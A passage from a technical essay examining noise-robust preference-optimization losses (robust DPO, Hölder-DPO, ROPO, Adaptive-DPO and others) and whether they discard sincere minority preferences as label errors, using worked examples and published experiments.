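Robust DPO and the likelihood with flips both correct a recorded vote share s to (s − e) / (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate that the developer assumes. With e = 0.2, the correction has these effects:

| Recorded split | Corrected split at e = 0.2 | Part of the minority's share that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 67/33 | 17% |
| 70/30 | 83/17 | 44% |
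| 80/20 | 100/0 | 100% |

A 90/10 split gives 117%, which isn't a probability, and training then widens the gap between the scores without limit.

If one click in five was a slip, the table is right, and a developer who set e to zero would leave the blunt reply with support that nobody meant to give it. If the minority meant its choices, the correction takes the most support from the smallest groups. A developer can also easily overcorrect when the data contain both dissent and errors. With 10% dissent and 12.5% flips, setting e to 0.125 turns the observed 80/20 split into 90/10, the true division of opinion, but setting it to 0.2 removes the 10% who dissented along with the errors.

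The formula is therefore sound, but it needs a flip rate that pooled pairs cannot provide. Chowdhury and colleagues choose theirs by cross-validation, which doesn't help here because the held-out pairs come from the same raters as the rest. Those pairs look the same whether the minority made mistakes or disagreed with the majority, so tuning gives the same flip rate e either way.

### The assumptions that fill the gap

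Noise-robust methods avoid the problem by assuming part of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that a single hidden reward determines the true preferences and that labels flip at random at a known rate below one half. They also describe noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous", which puts mistakes and near-ties in one category.

If a fifth of people really prefer the blunt reply, there is no single reward to recover. Their dissent is also not random. Someone who wants blunt advice before a presentation probably wants it before a job interview too, but agrees with everyone else about arithmetic, so no single flip rate fits all three prompts.

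The share of flipped ratings can be below one half across a whole dataset but above it in part of the data. Among people who like blunt advice, nearly every rating of a pair like this one counts as a flip. If these people judge most of the prompts on some topic, the method will treat their view as everyone's true preference on that topic.

Methods that discount or discard badly fitting pairs, such as Hölder-DPO and ROPO with its filter, assume that flipped pairs are improbable under the true preferences. A dissenter's rating is as improbable under the majority's preferences as a misclick, so these methods discount or discard a view as if it were an error. The assumption fails for near-ties, because a flipped choice between two equally good replies isn't improbable under anyone's preferences.

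*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to the gaps between responses but does not interpret the scale as annotation noise, because disagreement may come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences.

### How much of the disagreement is systematic?

Researchers who collect labels for text have worked for decades on how to tell a mistake from a dissent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces one line of methods back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 assumed that each item had one hidden correct label and treated every departure from it as rater error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed a name for disagreement that isn't error. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another and could select several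 labels if unsure. They selected only one in 83% of responses, so much of the variation was between people who each gave a clear answer.

The most detailed evidence on preference pairs comes from Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the likely causes of contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in a response, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively.

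We can't conclude that three quarters of disagreement is dissent, because the researchers inferred these causes from the prompts and responses. When three of them independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately. Also, when two adequate responses differ in length, one rater may firmly prefer the shorter one while another has little preference. The strength of the ratings is more informative. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters significantly preferred opposite responses. These pairs are unlikely to be near-ties, and they make up a little over a quarter of the contested pairs in MultiPref and more than half in HelpSteer2.

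Near-ties seem to be very common when raters can call a tie. When two people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on 10%. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other did not. A forced choice would have recorded each of those ties as a preference.

A group can split almost evenly between two options even when each member clearly prefers one. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared closely matched stories by leading models, and their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the disagreement had a pattern, since some raters put narrative clarity first and others emotional immediacy.

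Studies of scores can overstate how much the differences between raters affect comparisons of pairs. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed how three raters scored emojis that language models had produced for various sentences. General differences between raters accounted for 29% of the variance analysed, their reactions to particular sentences for 23%, and a residual for 33%. But a generous rater gives higher scores to both outputs in a pair, and so does a rater who likes the sentence. Both effects cancel when the outputs are compared, leaving mostly the residual, in which individual taste and noise are hard to separate.

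### Asking the same person twice

Having each person rate the same pair of replies twice shows whether minority votes are mistakes or dissent, which pooled votes cannot show. If everyone prefers the gentle reply but one click in five is a slip, a person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If instead one person in five prefers the other reply and nobody slips, everyone repeats their answer. In both cases, two different people agree 68% of the time.

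| Explanation of an 80/20 split | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% flips, no dissent | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone leans slightly towards the gentle reply | 68% | 68% |
| 10% dissent, 12.5% flips | 68% | 78% |
| 20% dissent, no flips | 68% | 100% |
| 20% poisoned ratings, always for the blunt reply | 68% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answer, since remembering it would make them look more consistent than they are. It also shows that asking the same question again can't distinguish mistakes from near-ties, or dissent from poisoning.

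In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of responses again, with their earlier choices hidden. They made the same choice 68% of the time. If every change was a slip, that corresponds to a flip rate of 20% per judgment. But some changes probably involved near-ties, since people repeated 74% of the choices they had originally called much better and only 59% of those they had called slightly better. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. With only 75 repeats, the 68% figure is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way. The study can't show how much of the disagreement between people was dissent, because each participant judged responses to their own queries.

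*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) measures raters' accuracy and self-consistency, though for labels instead of preference pairs. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect marked each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. Raters averaged 98.3% accuracy on test comments with a clear answer, and on 96 repeated comments they gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time.

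From this we can estimate how often the three raters would have disagreed if they had all held the same view. If each rater slips with probability e, one rater changes their answer on a repeat with probability 2e(1 − e), and three raters disagree with probability 3e(1 − e). Slips alone should make the three raters disagree 1.5 times as often as one rater changes an answer, or on about 10% of comments, but they disagreed on 34%. Unless the repeated comments were unusually easy, most of that disagreement reflects different views rather than slips. One reason may be that raters had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, since in the Moroccan group one person marked 33% of comments as sexist and another marked 55%.

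The correction formula could also use a slip rate estimated from repeated questions instead of a guess. If people change 6.6% of their answers when asked again, their slip rate is about 3.4%, and the correction would turn an 80/20 split into 82/18. A slip rate of 20%, the figure from the memory study, would make the same split unanimous, though near-ties inflate that figure. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people were inconsistent about 25% of the time, so the right value depends on the task.

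Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency isn't neutral noise either. They looked for people who had scored similar content more than once on a 100-point scale. One person scored the exchange of "Hello" and a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave two similar requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems harm scores of 100 and 0. Of 44 identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, the researchers judged that 25 gave no basis for a preference and that in 14 the person had formed a preference on the spot.

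In the harm data, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random flips would not lean in one direction like this. Removing the inconsistent raters is risky because it also removes many people who see less harm, and their leniency may be sincere. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters improves the trained model.

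### Names, more raters and reasons

Shirali and colleagues show that two judgements by the same person, even on different prompts, provide information about variation between people that anonymous ratings lack, so a developer doesn't always need to repeat the same question. Suppose a rater chooses between a gentle and a blunt reply for each of two similar users. Both choices favour the blunt reply 4% of the time in the population with 20% random flips, but 20% of the time in the population with 20% consistent dissenters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions comparisons of three responses as another way to distinguish subgroups, since each comparison contains several linked judgements by one person.

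Collecting labels from several raters per pair shows where people disagree, and recording who gave each label also shows whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested this with 150 simulated raters, 80% from one group and 20% from another. Each group had its own correct label for every item, and individual raters sometimes answered at random. Methods that assumed one correct label per item lost accuracy for the minority as the groups diverged. NUTMEG, which estimates a label for each group, recovered most of the labels of both. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for a comparable method that assumed one correct label per item.

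NUTMEG is still less accurate for small groups. When the minority made up 30% of raters in the simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10%, fifteen labels were too few to reach that accuracy. The simulation also follows NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares one view, so the method would treat a person who dissents from their own group as careless. On real ratings, it improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that the offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically by group. Demographic labels are therefore an unreliable substitute for knowing which ratings came from the same person.

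Near-ties are easier to record. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on graded scales whose middle level means the responses are about equal or the rater is unsure. The paper models this rating as a range of small score gaps on either side of zero, so training on it pulls the two responses' scores together instead of favoring one.

All of this helps only if the responses differ in ways that people care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when models gave four answers to an everyday prompt, 60–80% of the time none reflected traditional values or economic and physical security. People who hold those values can't express dissent by choosing among the other answers. The researchers therefore prompted a model for diverse responses and collected 233,319 comparisons in five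 countries. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 of the response sets. Many raters contributed several conversations, and 44% of the ratings came with a written explanation.

Raters' explanations can reveal what their choices leave out. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable and briefly explained why. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The explanations are more convincing. For example, two raters can accept different years for Malaysia's independence without either being mistaken, because one who accepts 1957 may have the Federation of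 Malaya in mind, while one who accepts 1963 is thinking of the formation of Malaysia.

The reasons people give for their answers can also reveal disagreement when the answers are identical. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, people chose the same label but understood the text differently. Poisoning is harder to detect with any of these records, because an attacker can answer consistently, rate under several names and write a plausible reason for every choice.

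## What tests of noise-robust training measured

Researchers testing noise-robust losses usually take a set of preference pairs, treat its labels as correct and reverse a random share of them. They then train a model with each loss and have an automatic judge score its responses. These experiments rarely use rater identities, repeated questions or written reasons. They can show how well a loss works when labels contain random errors, but they reveal much less about dissent because the reversed labels don't reflect anyone's preferences.

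### Hölder-DPO on reviews and dialogue

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on GPT2-large, a small language model, which continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The model wrote four continuations per review, giving six pairs. The researchers used scores from SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier, to label the better continuation in each pair. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded near-ties, and reversed 10–40% of the labels in the 10,000 training pairs. They also used SiEBERT to score the trained models.

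Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every flip rate, and its score fell only a little as the rate rose. The researchers also used the trained model to estimate the flip rate and flag suspicious pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, the results depended on γ, which sets how quickly a contradicting pair loses influence. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Average score | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs that were flagged |
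|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The best score came at γ = 6, where the estimate was closest to the true rate, but a developer who doesn't know the true rate can't choose γ this way. The default of 2 missed almost half of the flipped pairs. It also gives a symmetric loss, like those in Nishimori and colleagues' SymPO, so random flips should leave its best fit unchanged. Following the majority of labels is the right policy here because a single classifier supplied all the original labels.

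For dialogue, the researchers used Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data in which GPT-4's text replaces poor responses. They call their measure the GPT-4 win rate, although the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family. Hölder-DPO won most often with both base models and identified the flipped pairs almost perfectly. Identifying them may have been easy, since GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and a model could spot a flipped pair by recognising GPT-4's style in the response marked as worse.

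A harder test used OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. With the Ministral-8B model, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 60.6%, DPO 58.0% and robust DPO 57.4%. The order was the same with the larger NeMo-12B. Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO, which give less weight to badly fitting pairs, did better than the two losses that don't.

### What the 25% estimate measures

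Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's original data without adding flips, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Some algebra shows what this figure measures. If q is the probability that the trained model gives to a recorded choice, their formula simplifies to

estimate = 1 − (average of q) × (average of q^γ) / (average of q^(1+γ))

If q is close to 1 for three quarters of the labels and close to 0 for the rest, the estimate is 25%. That last quarter could be misclicks or the sincere choices of people with different values. Near-ties also raise the estimate. If q is 0.5 for half the labels and 1 for the others, the estimate at γ = 2 is 17%, even if nobody made a mistake. The estimate is zero only when the model is equally confident about every label, so it measures how unevenly the model fits the labels rather than how many labels are wrong.

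Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* and got a very different number. A program called Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples in the same dataset. It flagged 48% in SHP, another collection of human preferences, and only 1–6% in three others. If 48% of SHP's labels really were random flips, it would be almost useless as training data.

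In the judge's comparisons, every method won more often when trained without the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on this reduced data also beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full data.

### ROPO and the source of its gains

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on two instruction datasets and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and their summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. These are the win rates for Mistral-7B on two of the datasets:

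| Loss | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| Squared (IPO) | 88.5% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 45.2% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 75.8% |

The steepness of a loss's tail does not fully predict these results. The squared loss has an unlimited pull, and its score dropped the most on TL;DR with Mistral-7B. But with Llama-2-7B, 40% flips lowered its score by only 2.6 points, compared with 21.6 for DPO. One possible reason is that the squared loss stops widening a margin once it reaches ½, which may keep flipped pairs from getting far into the tail.

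ROPO led DPO by 16 points on TL;DR even without added label flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the data was already very noisy, but their results from adding the method's parts one at a time on UltraFeedback suggest another explanation. Without added flips, ROPO's loss alone won 89.2% of comparisons, slightly less than DPO. Filtering out high-loss pairs raised this to 89.4%, and ROPO overtook DPO only once the model also wrote new responses for the removed prompts. With 40% flips, the loss alone gained 3.7 points over DPO, and filtering added another 1.7.

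On TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, about 60% of the pairs in the filtered 20% were ones the researchers had flipped, compared with 34% when they ranked pairs by DPO's loss. The unflipped 40% could be mistakes already in the data, near-ties or dissent, but a flip test counts them all as wrongly removed.

A stronger reduction in the pull of contradicting labels helped with summaries, while a milder reduction helped with dialogue. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarising is the more objective task and that the milder reduction leads to more varied answers in dialogue.

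### Errors that depend on the pair

Raters probably choose the wrong response by mistake more often when responses are long or hard to follow. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates, for each pair, the probability that its label was flipped. Its method, FA-DPO, uses these flip rates in the likelihood that accounts for flips. It predicts each rate from the average and difference of the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the model and implicit scores. If a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds one half, training pushes the model towards the response that the rater rejected.

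Xu and colleagues assume that all raters share one underlying intention, which distraction or tampering corrupts. But people also differ in how long they like a response to be, so when two responses differ greatly in length, raters may disagree because they want different things. FA-DPO cannot distinguish this from carelessness and could assign such pairs a high flip rate for either reason.

SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, checks each label against the model's predictions for similar texts. It matches labels to predictions, with a penalty that grows as the texts differ more in meaning and as the label differs more from the prediction. It leaves the labels with the largest penalties unmatched and trains on the rest. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on the HelpSteer dataset, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on a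 safety dataset. The best results among 15 rival methods were 0.066 and 0.062. Language models trained with SelectiveRM's scores also gave safer answers to adversarial prompts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels at fixed rates in these experiments, although they argue that real noise depends on the content. At a fixed rate of 20%, most labels on any topic remain correct, so a label that contradicts those on similar prompts is probably wrong. Someone who wants blunt advice when nervous will contradict the other labels on every such prompt, and SelectiveRM would tend to discard her labels too.

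### How many random flips a standard loss can take

Standard losses can also withstand many random flips. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a family of losses that includes the logistic, squared and hinge losses. They represent prompts as points on a sphere in d dimensions, in two clusters that call for opposite answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, then after a limited amount of training the share of wrong predictions is, with high probability, at most

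C × exp(−dk² / (5(2 + k)))

where k measures how tightly the points cluster and C is a constant. The flip rate can be anything up to one half minus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs.

This is possible because each randomly flipped label offsets a correct one. At a flip rate of ε, the net signal in N labels is proportional to (1 − 2ε)N, while random variation grows only as √N. To keep the same precision, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

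Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express particular attitudes, with up to 50% of the labels flipped. One set of statements concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and another concerned a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The model's internal representations separated the two answers much more clearly for the acausal trade statements, and accuracy on those statements held up at higher flip rates under all three losses.

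Im and Li add that the theorem should still apply if the flip rate varies between pairs, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems to require the variation to be unrelated to the pairs' content. If the contradicting labels are concentrated on one topic and are the majority there, collecting more data would only reinforce them.

### Adaptive-DPO

Most of these papers count dissent as noise without discussing it. An exception is *When Preferences Diverge*, a study of image generators by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025). They divide "minority data" into errors and "valid but niche preferences", which reflect style, culture or personal taste. In one example, they asked 25 people to compare two images of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left image, but the dataset, Pick-a-Pic, records the right one as the winner, so the original rater agreed with the other seven.

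To simulate both kinds of minority data, the researchers reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Random reversal also turns some real minority labels into majority ones. If 10% of labels express a minority view and 30% of all labels are reversed, the share that appears to express that view rises to 34%, but only 7 of those 34 percentage points come from people who held it. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial minority differs from real ones, which may depend on how difficult the comparison is or how good the data is.

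Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares the current model with averaged versions from earlier in training. For each pair it calculates

c = 1 − average of σ(ρℓ)

s = variance of ℓ

weight = 1 / (1 + k₁ × s × c)

where ℓ is the pair's margin before multiplication by β, the average and variance run over the versions of the model, and ρ and k₁ are constants. The value of c is high if the versions contradict the label, which is meant to catch errors. The value of s is high if ℓ fluctuates between versions, which is meant to catch contested tastes. Zhang and colleagues call these quantities "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both come from versions of one model and neither uses any information about the raters.

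The method then multiplies the two signals, so it can't treat errors and tastes differently. At k₁ = 10, for example, a pair with c = 0.9 and s = 0.5 keeps 18% of its weight, whatever the reason for the unusual label. The method also requires a larger margin on pairs that it rates as typical of the majority.

The researchers measured success mainly with ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will like. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored −0.15 before preference training, the results were:

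| Labels reversed | DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

When 30% of the labels were reversed, Adaptive-DPO's score fell by 0.12 and DPO's fell by 0.21, so Adaptive-DPO was more robust. But most of its lead over DPO existed before any labels were reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute that lead to minority labels already in the data. Yet simply training on the preferred images, with no protection against noise, scored 0.31 and also beat DPO, and the researchers describe the resulting images as low in quality despite their good scores.

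Another of their experiments shows how much the result depends on how the images are scored. They relabelled every pair by majority vote among the original rater and four automatic scorers, including ImageReward, so the scorers could overrule the person. DPO trained on these labels scored 0.32 on ImageReward, twice the score of DPO trained on people's own choices. The new labels may have been more accurate, but a model would also score higher simply by learning to agree with the scorers.

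### What a single judge cannot register

Most of these experiments score a model against one standard, such as a reward model, GPT-4 or the dataset's original labels. Suppose that 80% of nervous presenters want a gentle reply and 20% a blunt one, and that the judge always prefers the gentle one. This table shows how often three models would give a reply that the judge, or the users in each group, would prefer:

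| Model's behaviour | Judge | Users who want gentleness | Users who want bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blunt one time in five, at random | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Gives each user the preferred style | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The judge scores the model that satisfies everyone 20 points lower than the one that never satisfies the minority. If training removed the preference for blunt advice entirely, the test would record an improvement. A better judge with a single standard would have the same problem, because it would have no information about which user each reply is for.

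Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly assume that the majority's opinion is the target and that "minority opinions deviating from this majority are noise to be filtered out". They consider this assumption reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, but potentially harmful in discussions where people form opinions.

The paper's best evidence that the method removes bad data rather than legitimate views comes from reading the pairs it deleted from Anthropic's dataset. Often the user asked for something a model should refuse, and both responses complied. A developer may reasonably drop such a pair whichever response the rater chose, since neither is a good example to learn from.

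Fujisawa and colleagues print two of the deleted pairs, and the labels on both may well be correct. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine at a party, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker in someone's belongings. Both times the rater preferred the less informative reply. The researchers call these labels flips "from a helpfulness perspective", but the dataset also covers harmlessness, and a rater who cares about harm could have chosen the same replies on purpose.

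### A test with known raters

To find out whether a method removes mistakes or dissent, researchers would need to know who gave each rating. They could start with a dataset in which several people judged the same pairs and each person judged many. They would use part of each person's ratings to find people who consistently share a view, and the rest for training and testing. Some pairs would appear twice so they could measure how often people change their answers.

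Researchers would then train a model with each loss, first on the original ratings and again after flipping a known share of them. For each group, they would report how well the model predicts that group's held-out choices and how much the method reduces the weight of its ratings. They should also compare the model's probabilities with the actual split of votes, since a model can rank the majority's favourite first but give it a probability near 100% when only 60% of raters chose it.

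Measuring accuracy for a small group of raters requires a large test set. Golden HH has 2,310 test pairs. If each pair had one rating, a group that supplied 10% of the ratings would have only 231. An accuracy near 50% on those ratings would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is more than Hölder-DPO's lead over DPO on OASST1.

The repeated questions would show whether a method removes mistakes or dissent. If it removes mistakes, people should often reverse those ratings when asked again, and the method should remove a similar share from groups that are equally careful. If it instead deletes 5% of the majority's ratings and 60% of a minority's, and the minority gives the same answers the second time, the ratings it deleted from the minority would be mostly dissent, even if the judge's win rate had gone up.

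## When limiting influence silences a group

Flip experiments cannot show whether a training method silences people who disagree with the majority, but we can set out what would have to be true. Suppose a fifth of raters sincerely want blunt replies for nervous users. A loss that limits the influence of unusual ratings silences them if:

1. their ratings have very negative margins under the fitted model
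2. the loss lowers the pull of those ratings for that reason
3. no other training data carries the same preference
4. the trained model behaves differently as a result
5. the preference had a claim to influence the model.

The argument needs all five, and each can fail under realistic conditions.

### A group that the model can recognise

Under DPO's logistic loss, an 80/20 split leaves the minority's margins at −1.39, which is not very negative. They reach −4.6 only when the split is 99/1. Under the sigmoid loss or Hölder-DPO's default setting, no finite gap between the scores minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the minority's margins down. Very negative margins under these losses are therefore partly caused by the loss itself.

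These figures assume that nothing in the prompts shows which users want bluntness. Suppose 1,000 ratings concern nervous users and 200 of them favour the blunt reply. In 250 of the prompts, the user asks for candour with a phrase like "don't sugar-coat it". The blunt reply wins 150 of those 250 comparisons and 50 of the other 750. A flexible model can learn a separate gap for each kind of prompt. Under the logistic loss, the blunt reply then leads by 0.41 where users asked for candour and trails by 2.64 elsewhere.

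Three quarters of the blunt ratings now have a positive margin, so the argument no longer applies to them. The margin for the other 50 has fallen from −1.39 to −2.64, because the model has learned that people who want bluntness usually say so.

Whether prompts contain such clues depends partly on who writes them. The topic and wording can reveal raters' preferences when they judge their own conversations, but not when contractors judge prompts written by strangers.

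The responses can also contain clues. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped labels in Anthropic's dialogue data according to response length, which built a preference for shorter replies into the data. When they flipped 20% or more, Dr. DPO became less accurate than plain DPO. This is probably because the model learned this preference as a rule and Dr. DPO then discounted the correct labels that contradicted it. The researchers count this as a failure because the flips were artificial. But if the flipped labels had come from people who like brevity, Dr. DPO's redescending loss might have given that group more influence than DPO would.

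Training doesn't always teach a model what distinguishes a group. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) tested α-loss, a classification loss that resists random label errors. The resulting model misclassified true minority examples at every noise level.

### Groups that training reaches late

The argument doesn't apply to standard DPO, because the logistic loss doesn't reduce the influence of contradicting ratings. A group can still lose its influence with DPO if β is small, as it can under the hinge loss, which follows the majority.

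When a loss redescends, the order in which the model learns patterns matters. Training often picks up broad patterns before exceptions. Most nervous users prefer gentle replies, so if a recognisable group of them doesn't, the margins on that group's prompts may fall well below zero before the model learns how the group differs.

Suppose one of the group's ratings could then move its own margin with nothing pulling the other way. This table shows how long the margin would take to climb back to zero, assuming all three losses pull equally hard at that point. One unit is the time a constant pull of 1 would take to raise the margin by 1.

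| Starting margin | Logistic (DPO) | Sigmoid | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| −5 | 6.0 | 79 | 1,455 |
| −10 | 11 | 11,023 | about 30 million |

All three losses would eventually fit this rating. At −2, the choice of loss makes only a modest difference to how long that takes. At −10, the logistic loss recovers quickly, but the other two take so long that they effectively never recover. ROPO avoids the worst delays because its pull on contradicting ratings never falls below about a quarter of its maximum.

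Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed the same problem in image classification. They trained networks on clean labels with mean absolute error, whose pull has the same formula as the sigmoid loss's. The network learned 98.7% of its training data when there were ten classes of image, but only 10.3% when there were a hundred. With cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss, the same network learned 99.97% of the hundred-class data.

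The difference arises because an untrained network spreads its probability over all the classes, so the correct label starts at a disadvantage that grows with the number of classes. Ou and Zhang's approximation puts the average starting margin at about −2.6 for ten classes, where the pull is about 26% of its maximum, and −5.1 for a hundred, where it is about 2.4%. With a hundred classes, most margins hardly improved before the step size, which gradually shrinks during training, reached zero.

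DPO avoids this disadvantage because its margins start at zero, and developers can reduce the risk of later delays by mixing losses. When Ou and Zhang combined mean absolute error with a loss whose gradient is largest at the start, the network learned 92.3% of the hundred-class data, compared with 31.6% using the second loss alone. They also found that changing the step-size schedule could make a robust loss vulnerable to label errors, or make cross-entropy look robust.

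The delay also helps make these losses useful. Models tend to learn mislabelled examples slowly or even unlearn them, and a redescending loss then gives those examples little influence. But models may also be slow to learn a small group's correct labels, because there are few of them. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves a related result for loss correction, the technique behind robust DPO. Correction usually improves predictions for inputs that appear often in the data, but for rare inputs it has a real chance of doing worse than memorising the noisy labels.

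*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) created a 30% minority by inverting some images, then tried three noise-resistant methods, one of them a robust loss. The methods worked better for the majority, and even a few label errors still distorted the model's probabilities for the minority.

### Evidence from gradient clipping

The closest controlled evidence comes from differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and then adds noise. Clipping is milder than a redescending loss because it caps the influence of a badly fitting example without reducing it towards zero.

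Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, separated the harm that private training does to a group into a clipping part and a noise part. For a small training step, the clipping part is approximately

step size × g_group · (g − g_clipped)

where g_group is the group's average gradient, and g and g_clipped are the average gradients over all the data before and after clipping. A group is therefore harmed when clipping removes the part of the step that would have helped it. This happens mainly to groups with large gradients, and in the experiments a group's size mattered less. The noise part mainly harms groups whose examples have large inputs or lie close to the boundary between two answers.

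Their theorem about clipping guarantees greater harm to a 20% minority only if the minority's average gradient is at least 12 times the majority's plus 14 times the clipping limit. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, found that the bound behind the theorem missed real harm to a group in census data. They argue that the main harm comes from a change in the direction of the training step.

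Suppose 80 ratings each pull towards the gentle reply with a gradient of 0.5, and 20 each pull towards the blunt one with a gradient of 3. The totals are 40 and 60, so the step favours the blunt reply. Clipping each gradient at 1 leaves the gentle total at 40 but lowers the blunt total to 20, so the step now favours the gentle reply. Dividing every gradient by 3 would also bring them all within the limit, but the step would still favour the blunt reply, and a larger step size could restore its original length.

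Esipova and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, after removing most of the 8s so that they made up only about 1% of the training data. Their method scales all gradients by a common factor and clips only those that are still too large:

| Training method | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| Standard private training | 89.0% | 26.3% |
| Private training with common scaling | 92.0% | 65.5% |

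These results include the effect of the added noise. In a separate comparison without noise, the researchers reproduced one effect of clipping at a time. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% when they only shortened the steps and 84.1% when they only changed their direction.

Zhao and colleagues studied clipping limits that adjust during training, the kind that turned a 60/40 split into a majority vote. They set a minimum value for the limit and compared the results on two image datasets. Skewed MNIST has about 600 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of every other digit. Fashion MNIST has equal numbers of each type of clothing, but its pullovers, coats and shirts are easy to confuse.

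The floor raised accuracy on the worst-served class by more than 10 percentage points over an adaptive limit without one, by 7 points over automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to roughly the same length, and by 5 points over a constant limit. The improvement on Fashion MNIST shows that a class doesn't have to be small to lose out, because classes that are equally common but easily confused also have large gradients late in training. A fixed floor of 0.1 worked nearly as well as one tuned for each dataset.

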